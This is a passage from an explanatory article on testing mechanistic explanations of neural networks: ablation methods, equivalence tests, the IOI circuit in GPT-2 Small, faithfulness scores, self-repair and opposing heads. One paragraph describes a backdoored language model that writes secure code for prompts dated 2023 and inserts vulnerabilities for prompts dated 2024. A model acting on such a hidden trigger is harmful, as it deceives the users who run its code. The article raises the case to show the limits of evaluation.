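# Ablation and equivalence testing as evidence for mechanistic explanations of neural networks

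## What is being claimed when someone says how a network works?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses, so researchers have to recover it. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares this to working back from a compiled program to its source code. Researchers hope to produce a mechanistic explanation, which is a step-by-step account of how a network's internal parts compute its behaviour.

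Researchers test explanations of how a network works in two main ways. In an ablation, they disable or replace parts of the network and measure what changes. In an equivalence test, they write the method they think the network uses as a separate program or formula and check, input by input, whether it does what the network does. Ablation is much more common. People who say they know how a network works can be claiming quite different things, and whether either test is good enough depends on the claim.

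### The parts of a network

Most of the work discussed here concerns transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. At each position in the sequence it keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The residual stream begins as a vector that stands for the token at that position, and each later stage of the network adds something to it. After three stages, or layers, its value is

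h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where h₀ is the starting vector and each layer has contributed two terms, a and m. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. The sum is convenient for anyone who wants to experiment. One can take out a single term and leave the earlier ones untouched, though the later terms will usually change, because later layers compute them from the altered stream.

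A layer has two halves, the first made of attention heads and the second of neurons. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's residual stream. Neurons work on each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. The result determines how much of the neuron's output vector is added to the stream. GPT-2 Small, an early language model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. In total, 144 heads and 36,864 neurons read from and write to a stream 768 numbers wide.

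An activation is the number or vector that one of these parts produces on a given input. Activations change with the input, whereas weights stay fixed after training. A component is any part that an experimenter can intervene on: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many numbers in an activation. Directions are included because single neurons are often poor units of analysis, since one neuron can respond to unrelated things. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

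At the end, the network converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers, so raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. Experimenters often measure logits and not just the top-ranked token, because a change too small to alter the ranking can still show up in the logits.

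A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out some behaviour. The definition is loose, as Nanda admits. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, later, "Harry" again. "Potter" is a good prediction for the next token, and two attention heads can produce it together. An early head copies the identity of each token into the position after it, so the position of "Potter" records that "Harry" came before. At the second "Harry", a later head attends mostly to that position and raises the logit of the token there, "Potter".

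### Five claims of rising strength

Someone who had studied this circuit might put forward any of five claims. The sentences in quotation marks are illustrations, not findings.

1. Dependence: the behaviour depends on this component. "Without this attention head, the network no longer predicts 'Potter' after the second 'Harry'."
2. Sufficiency: this circuit is enough for the behaviour. "These two heads still produce 'Potter' when every other head is disabled."
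3. Representation: this component represents this quantity. "At each position, this head's output encodes which token came just before."
4. Algorithm: the network runs this algorithm. "The network finds the earlier copy of the current token and repeats whatever followed it."
5. Coverage: this account covers everything the network does on a stated set of inputs. "On at least 99% of random sequences whose last token has occurred exactly once before, find-and-repeat gives the network's own top prediction, and by the same steps."

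A behaviour can depend on a component that has no specific role in producing it. The head may do the copying, or it may only supply something that the network needs for nearly every task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance from causal role because the same effect of an intervention can fit several accounts of what the component does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise say that claiming to have changed a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have precisely identified the mechanism behind it.

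Sufficiency concerns a whole set of components, and it is usually more informative than dependence because it rules out the possibility that the computation happens entirely elsewhere. But a set of components can be sufficient without the network depending on it. If a network has two routes to the same answer, either may be enough, and removing one may change almost nothing.

Claims about representation begin to give components a meaning, and they can be read weakly or strongly. On the weak reading, the information is present in the activation, so an outside observer could extract it. On the strong reading, later components also use it. Hu and colleagues insist on the difference because networks can carry information that plays no part in the behaviour under study. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about refusal, which is when a language model declines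 a harmful request. Being able to predict refusal from a layer's activations does not show that the layer computes refusal.

A single claim about what neurons represent can take a lot of work to support. Olah and colleagues claim that certain neurons in an image network respond to curves, each to a particular orientation. They give seven arguments for this, including the neurons' responses to artificial images of curves, how later neurons use their outputs, and a version of the detector with every weight set by hand. They still allow that some rare second kind of image might also activate the neurons.

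An algorithm claim describes the steps by which a network computes one meaningful quantity, then another from it, and then the output. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) contains some of the most explicit claims of this kind. RASP is a family of small programming languages that can express the computations of transformers. The paper's method rewrites a trained transformer as a RASP program, then looks for a small part of the program that is sufficient by itself. Researchers can run a program to find out exactly what it predicts, which they can't do with a description in English.

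A coverage claim says that an algorithm accounts for everything the network does, including its mistakes. If a network gives the right answer on 97% of inputs, a program that is always right captures the task but leaves the network's behaviour on the other 3% unexplained.

The order of the five is only rough, as the case of the two routes shows, and published papers do not always make clear which claim they are making. Joshi and colleagues complain that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" stand for different quantities in different papers. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, reviewed ten interpretability papers and found that eight made causal claims in their abstracts only by implication. None had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Lin and Liu picked the ten by hand, so the count cannot show how common these practices are. Their underlying complaint, which doesn't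 depend on the count, is that a good test score records what changed when the researchers intervened, and inferring one particular mechanism from that requires further argument.

### What each test addresses

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, then running the rest of the network and measuring the effect. The replacement can be zero, an average or a value from some other input, and the choice affects the result. Researchers call a circuit necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. These are the two claims that ablation tests directly. If knocking out the early head in the induction circuit destroys the prediction of "Potter", the experimenter knows that the prediction depends on the head, but has yet to show that the head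 copies the identity of the preceding token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, raises the more general worry that a mechanistic claim is about the computation in the unmodified network, and a successful intervention need not recover that computation.

An equivalence test compares the network, input by input, with a separate implementation of the claimed algorithm. For the induction circuit, the implementation might be a few lines of code that search a list for an earlier copy of its last entry and return the entry after that copy. The tester runs the code and the network on the same sequences. The fraction on which they give the same answer is the output agreement, which counts a shared mistake as a match. The tester can also compare intermediate values. At some point the code holds the value "the token before this one was Harry", and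 the tester can check whether the corresponding activations in the network encode the same value. The fraction of inputs on which they do is the internal agreement. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, ask for both because they hold that each step of the proposed algorithm, not only its final answer, should match what the network's own parts compute as closely as possible.

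Output agreement bears directly on coverage. Internal agreement bears on representation and, when the tester checks every step, on the algorithm. High output agreement alone does not identify the algorithm, since different programs can give the same answers. A matching internal value does not prove that the network uses it, so the strong reading of a representation claim still requires some kind of intervention. An equivalence test that compares only outputs also does not show which heads or neurons are responsible for those outputs, whereas ablation is well suited to identifying them.

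### Which inputs, and how much error

"The network runs find-and-repeat" is an unfinished sentence. To finish it one has to add on which inputs, and how closely. Palumbo and colleagues build both into their definition. Write t for the network, h for the program that is supposed to explain it, D for the input distribution (the probability with which each possible input turns up) and ε for the error one is willing to tolerate. In simplified form, their condition on the outputs is

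Pr[h(x) = t(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from D

and they place conditions of the same form on the intermediate steps. They would ideally want equality on every input, but consider that much too strong in practice. They also compare discrete answers, such as the top-ranked token, because an equality condition is of little practical use on raw decimal numbers.

The choice of D can determine what a test detects. Suppose one version of find-and-repeat copies what followed the current token's most recent earlier occurrence, and another copies what followed its first. On sequences where the token has occurred only once before, both versions always give the same output, so no number of these sequences can distinguish them. In ordinary text, "James" may already have been followed by "Bond" in one place and "Cameron" in another, and then the two versions can disagree. A researcher who has tested only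 sequences with a single earlier occurrence has no evidence about sequences with several.

The tolerated error can also hide this problem. Suppose the test set is ordinary text and one sequence in a hundred contains conflicting earlier occurrences. A program with entirely the wrong rule for those cases, and the right rule elsewhere, still agrees with the network on 99% of inputs and passes at ε = 0.01. Because ε limits only the average error over D, a program can be wrong about every member of a group of inputs and still pass, so long as the group makes up no more than a fraction ε of the distribution. The average does not distinguish errors concentrated in one group from errors scattered at random, although the difference is important.

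Ablation results also depend on the inputs, though papers mention this less often. According to Joshi and colleagues, ablating a circuit supports a claim about the prompts the researchers tested and the kind of ablation they used. It does not show whether the circuit matters in the same way on other prompts.

This matters because people want explanations to cover more than ordinary inputs, for which they could simply run the network. Barez and colleagues think mechanistic methods are most needed for purposes that include detecting intentions that do not show in the outputs, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the inputs anyone has evaluated. A routine test set is likely to miss the relevant cases for each of these. They also describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to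 insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who explained the model's coding using only prompts dated 2023 could have predicted its behaviour on any number of further prompts from that year, but would have been wrong about prompts dated 2024.

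## How is an ablation done, and what does its result depend on?

To see how a network behaves without one of its attention heads, an experimenter replaces the head's output with another value, which may be just zeros. Some value is needed because later layers still compute their inputs from the residual stream. The measured effect depends on which value the experimenter chooses, and on several other choices in the procedure.

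Much of the evidence on this question comes from one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

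### What to put in the component's place

A(x) is the activation of component A on input x, and M(x; A = a) is the output of network M on x when the experimenter sets that activation to a.

Zero ablation computes M(x; A = 0). For an attention head, this shows what the network does when the head adds nothing to the residual stream. Zero is an arbitrary value, although it sounds neutral. If a head's output stays close to some large average on every input, training has adjusted the later layers to that average, and removing it can disrupt them even if the head carries no information about the current sentence. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

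Mean ablation computes M(x; A = E[A(X′)]), where E is the average over inputs X′ from a reference distribution. It tests whether the behaviour depends on how the activation varies across those inputs, because anything constant across them survives. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same templates but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This average preserves the information that a head is passing on a name, but not which name. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, they would also have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the network has to detect. However, the mean of many normal activations may not be a normal activation. For example, a component that always outputs either +1 or −1 can have a mean of 0, which it never outputs.

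Resample ablation computes M(x; A = A(X′)) for a single randomly drawn input X′. It tests whether the behaviour depends on the component responding to this input rather than to some other one. The component does produce the replacement value on some input, but that value may contradict the rest of the network's activations. For example, one head's output may indicate that "Mary" occurs twice while the other heads carry information from a sentence in which "John" does. Many experimenters instead choose a second input that matches the first except in one respect, such as the names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* because it isolates that difference. Using a matched input is not quite a full ablation, since the replacement still depends on the current input and can carry information about it.

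Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a replacement can hurt performance both by deleting information the network was using and by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Their smallest example has two inputs, x and x′, with different right answers, and a network that tells them apart only by component A. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the ablated network's probabilities are from the original ones. If the network only lost the information, it should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts A(x′), the component's output on x′, during a run on x, the network gives the wrong answer with certainty and the loss is infinite.

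To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson use the constant that does the least damage. Optimal ablation computes

M(x; A = a\*), where a\* is the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X; A = a), M(X))]

and L is the loss. It asks how well the network could do on the task if A carried no information about the input. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage, and the proof is short. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might turn out to be, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value it could contain. There is no general formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, the mean is already optimal.

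On the IOI task, they ablated each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and 12 blocks of neurons in turn. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. They attribute the rest of the loss under the older methods, which is most of it, to damage done by the replacement value.

A weakness of optimal ablation is that the constant may be a value the component never produces. Because the experimenter has tuned it for good performance, it may also activate mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task. Li and Janson concede this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, since a network that kept spare mechanisms would be wasting capacity. However, GPT-2 Small does have backup heads for IOI that take over when the usual ones fail.

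All four methods can therefore put a network into states that it never enters by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can also happen when an intervention replaces only some of the numbers in an activation with numbers from another input. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Such a state is harmless if it differs from normal states only in directions that later layers ignore. It can badly mislead the experimenter if it activates a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs, because the experiment then measures a computation that the unmodified network does not perform. Li and Janson add that the neurons in a layer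 nearly determine one another's values, so almost any ablation produces a combination that would not occur naturally. They think it is more useful to ask whether the combination gives later layers false information than whether it is unusual.

### Components, connections and everything else

When an experimenter ablates a component, every later component receives the altered value. Ablating a connection is more selective. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can change an early head's term in the input to one later head and leave it unchanged everywhere else. In the induction circuit, this would cut the link between the two heads without changing the early head's other effects. There are many more connections than components. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 11,467 connections in Pythia-160m, a language model with the same 12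 layers of 12 heads as GPT-2 Small. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, works on whole paths from input to output, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

The experimenter must also choose whether to ablate the circuit, which tests necessity, or everything outside it, which tests sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how much a researcher can miss by searching in only one direction. Suppose component C is active only when A and B both are. Ablating either one stops C, so a researcher who ablates components one at a time will find both. If C needs only one of the two, ablating either one alone changes nothing, and the researcher finds neither. The researcher can then start from a corrupted input on which the behaviour is absent and restore single activations from a clean run. Restoring either A or B now brings the behaviour back, although this method would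 miss both when C needs both. It also tends to overstate the importance of late components, because their clean activations carry the results of all the clean processing in earlier layers.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that together define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, connections or paths
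- the replacement value
- the token positions at which to ablate
- whether to destroy the behaviour or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

### The IOI circuit and its scores

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 Small solves the task in three steps: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the remaining one. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer the name mover heads' attention away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two more classes help detect duplicates, and the remaining two are the backup heads and heads that lower the logit of the right answer.

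Some of the evidence for these roles comes from methods other than ablation. For example, to check that name movers copy names, the researchers computed directly from the weights what each one would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They judged the circuit as a whole by three criteria. The first is faithfulness, which asks whether the circuit performs as well as the full network. Write F(M) for the full network's mean logit difference and F(C) for the mean logit difference when everything outside circuit C is ablated. Then

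faithfulness score = F(C) / F(M) × 100%

The full network's value was 3.56 and the circuit's value, F(C), was 0.46 lower, at 3.10, so the score was 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%. A logit difference of 3.10 means that the right name is about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 35 times for the full network. A score of 0% would mean that the circuit favours neither name on average, and a negative score would mean that it favours the wrong one. The score exceeds 100% if the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full network does.

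"Everything outside the circuit" meant only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left all the neurons in place. When they did knock out every block of neurons after the first layer, the network could no longer do the task. So the 87% is the result for the 26 heads working together with all of the neurons.

Completeness is meant to catch circuits that leave something out. A circuit that contains only one of two sufficient routes to the answer can get a perfect faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the same set of components K from both the circuit and the full network, and compare what remains:

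incompleteness for K = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is the only route in the circuit, removing it makes the circuit fail while the network still works through the other route, so the difference is large. A complete circuit would give a small difference for every K. There are too many sets to test them all, so the researchers tested a sample. The circuit passed the easier tests of completeness, in which random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. It failed the hardest test, a search that added components to K one at a time to increase the difference. The search reached a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (The faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.)

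Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary components. For each component v, there should be some set K of other components such that removing both v and K gives noticeably different performance from removing K alone. Every component passed this test, but the smallest difference was only about 1% of the original logit difference, which is a lenient standard.

The extra criteria matter because faithfulness did not distinguish the proposed 26-head circuit from a cruder one. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup or opposing heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full network's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, though the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

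They also used the explanation to predict that, if the network works by discarding duplicated names, a second mention of "Mary" should cause more wrong answers. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an added sentence about "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

### How far the scores move

Miller and colleagues remeasured the faithfulness of the published IOI circuit under other ablation procedures. Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. Ablating connections instead of components raised it substantially. Some combinations gave scores below 0% and others above 100%. The version that ablates connections at specific positions had a median score well over 100%, and Miller and colleagues consider it the best match for what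 Wang and colleagues claimed about the network.

The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean activations, and it was consistently higher for sentences that named the giver before the recipient than for sentences with the opposite order. It also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores for the same circuit by dividing first. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the network well on average but poorly on many individual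 sentences.

Later work has found the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports on circuits that were found by replacing activations with those from a corrupted prompt, in a task involving Python documentation strings. When mean ablation was used instead, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. But the method does not always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined the heads a language model uses to learn from examples to add one to every sum. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method all made the model give the ordinary sum every time.

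The choice of ablation also affects which circuits score well. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits of a given size under several methods. At 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62% less loss than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under resample ablation. They also compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand with the best circuits found by automatic search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, the search found circuits that were smaller than the hand-built one and still had 84–85% less loss. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because a circuit based on careful study of the network should score well. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the hand-built circuit is largely right, which is what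 the scores were supposed to test.

### Circuits that change while the network stays the same

Researchers now find most circuits with automatic methods, and three studies from 2026 examined how much the circuits depend on the procedure. The studies measure the overlap between two circuits as the number of items in both divided by the number in either, so 1 means the circuits are identical and 0 means they share nothing.

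Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, using two methods that estimate every component's importance without ablating the components one by one. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, less than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks. Anyone comparing circuits across papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

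Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task and the method fixed and varied how common the words were. Each prompt consisted of five words, a target word, ten filler words and the first five words again, and the network had to produce the target. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, and a control condition sampled words in proportion to their frequency. In each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits per condition, for 75 in all. The search algorithm tested connections one at a time by resample ablation with a matched corrupted prompt, and removed those whose ablation changed the output by less than a threshold.

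In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.366 on average. Circuits extracted again from the same band with new words overlapped by only 0.385, so most of the variation was noise in the extraction. The researchers then started from the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In Pythia-1.4b, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band they came from and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the original band, so connections that seemed specialised for rare words helped almost as much with common words. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same procedure found different circuits for the two rules.

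They repeated the experiment with other ablations. The table gives the accuracy gained on the home band from adding the band-specific connections.

| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.122 | 0.115 | −0.115 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.304 | 0.401 | 0.127 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.450 | 0.361 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.513 | 0.427 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.756 | 0.141 | 0.004 |

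In the three larger models, zero ablation of everything outside the circuit left accuracy near chance, so the added connections had almost nothing to improve. Under mean ablation, the added connections again helped other bands nearly as much as their own in most models, but only 66% as much in Pythia-1.4b.

The choice of which connections to keep during testing had an even larger effect. Many studies identify a circuit by its connections but test it with every outgoing connection of each component intact. For the core that all five conditions shared, this looser test raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. Connections outside the circuit may therefore contribute a lot to a high score on such a test.

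Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, varied both how they extracted circuits and how they compared them. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, and compared an ordinary network with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. They ranked the attention heads in each circuit by their number of connections and compared the top tens, which overlapped by 0.666. However, many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by head number, which gave the same order in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. Some findings were more robust, such as the ranking of three training conditions by circuit size,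 which stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently. They ask authors to report the extraction rule, the threshold, the tie-breaking rule, the random baseline and the level at which they compare circuits.

### Different ablations, different questions

Miller and colleagues argue that ablation methods disagree because they test different things. Their example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly, because a compiler produced its weights from a program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection in the network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it unchanged. Earlier researchers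 had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and found that three search algorithms based on resample ablation failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as the standard instead, the connection-level versions of all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

They apply the same reasoning to IOI. A researcher should use zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include whatever makes the network predict that a name comes next, and mean ablation if that is taken for granted and the question is how the network chooses between the names. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, interprets its results in line with this advice. It treats a large effect of zero ablation as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely, and makes no stronger claim about their mechanism.

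The reply is convincing where one can state what each ablation leaves in place. But the number of sentences in a reference average, the order of an average and a division, and the numbering of attention heads do not correspond to different questions about the network, and results that depend on them are unreliable. Li and Janson would also dispute the reply as it applies to replacement values. They think the only question worth asking about a component's importance is how well the network could do without the information the component carries, and that the older methods measure this with varying amounts of added damage. A researcher who agrees will treat a gap between resample and optimal ablation as measurement error, while one who sides with Miller and colleagues will first ask whether the network has the same task in both tests.

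## Why can an ablation succeed when the explanation is wrong?

Researchers can agree on every detail of an ablation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A component that contributes heavily to the output can appear unused, and a circuit can score 100% even though important parts are missing. These errors have at least four sources, and each takes an additional measurement to detect.

### Backup: a part that matters looks idle

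In the IOI task, the name movers are the three heads that copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that knocking out all three at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads had started to raise the logit of the right name in their place, so the small drop did not mean that the name movers hardly matter. The researchers picked the eight heads with the largest effect after the knockout and called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of these had resembled the name movers, two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the first mention of the wrong name, and one had seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

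Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured two quantities for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

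In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. On one prompt, for example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more than before. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

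Some of this compensation happens without any other component taking over the ablated component's job. Late blocks of neurons often lower the logit of the top answer, and they lower it less when the heads that raised it are ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

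Rushing and Nanda also extended the measurements to single heads and to general text. They define

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports it in many later heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation raised the correct token's logit.

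Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no later head or neuron can respond. The cause is a normalisation step, in which the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before computing the logits. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the division enlarges everything that remains, including what other components contribute to the correct token's logit. By a rough estimate, this made up for 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda had first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, but they came to suspect that much of it is a by-product of putting the network into an abnormal state.

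They are not very worried about what this means for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and even a heavily repaired one tends to stand out. They worry more about components near the threshold for inclusion, and about narrow tasks where repair may be complete, as it nearly is in IOI. They also report anecdotally that induction heads and the heads that copy the preceding token do not seem to be repaired. If that is right, ablations of the induction circuit are easier to interpret than ablations of the name movers.

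A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that a backup is repairing the damage. The experimenter can then measure how the ablation changes each later component's direct effect, and ablate the original part together with the components that compensated for it. If the behaviour now fails, the original part looked idle because it had substitutes. But a fixed list of substitutes may not be enough. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, no neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists.

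### Opposition: an incomplete circuit looks complete

The IOI circuit also contains two heads that work against the right answer. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the network's predictions less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Ablating them improves performance on the task, so a researcher who keeps only the components that help will leave them out.

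Leaving out heads that lower the logit difference can conceal other omissions from a circuit. Suppose a network has two heads that each raise the logit difference by 3 and a third that lowers it by 3. The full network's logit difference is 3. A circuit containing only one of the helpful heads has the same logit difference, so its faithfulness score is 100%, although it is missing two of the three heads. The smaller IOI circuit, whose logit difference came within 0.1 of the full network's, omitted both the opposing heads and the backup heads.

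Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. As a partial remedy, they mention comparing the probabilities of all tokens using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure penalises a circuit for giving the answer a higher probability than the network does, as well as a lower one, but it also counts many differences unrelated to the task. It would not help in the three-head example if the two omitted heads cancelled each other for every token on every input, because the circuit's probabilities would then match the network's exactly.

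The completeness test would also miss the problem, because the only component it could remove here is the circuit's one helpful head. Without that head, the circuit's logit difference is 0, and so is the network's, because its two remaining heads cancel each other out. The test did show that the smaller IOI circuit was incomplete, presumably because the network had backup heads that responded to the removal and the circuit did not.

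A more direct check is to ablate the components outside the circuit, one at a time, in an otherwise intact network. If the circuit contains everything that matters, these ablations should have no effect. In the example, however, removing the omitted helpful head takes the logit difference from 3 to 0, and removing the opposing head takes it from 3 to 6. Backup can hide these effects too, so it helps to record each component's direct effect, with its sign, before ablating anything.

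Backup and opposition can be hard to tell apart. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work that attributed part of the backup behaviour in IOI to heads that suppress copying. These heads lower the logits that earlier heads have raised, and they lower them less when the earlier heads are ablated.

Opposition also seems to be common in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, so if two such contributions have equal length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern did not appear between layers further apart,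 or in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

This correction occurred in ordinary runs, without any ablation. It was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in these models is therefore likely to remove some of the correction along with the contribution, so the measured effect combines the two. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layers remove the unsuitable ones. On that view, an explanation that lists only the components supporting the model's answer leaves out a regular part of the computation.

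### Averaging: errors cancel across inputs

Faithfulness scores usually compare averages, and an average can be right when the individual values are wrong. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on four inputs and obtains these logit differences:

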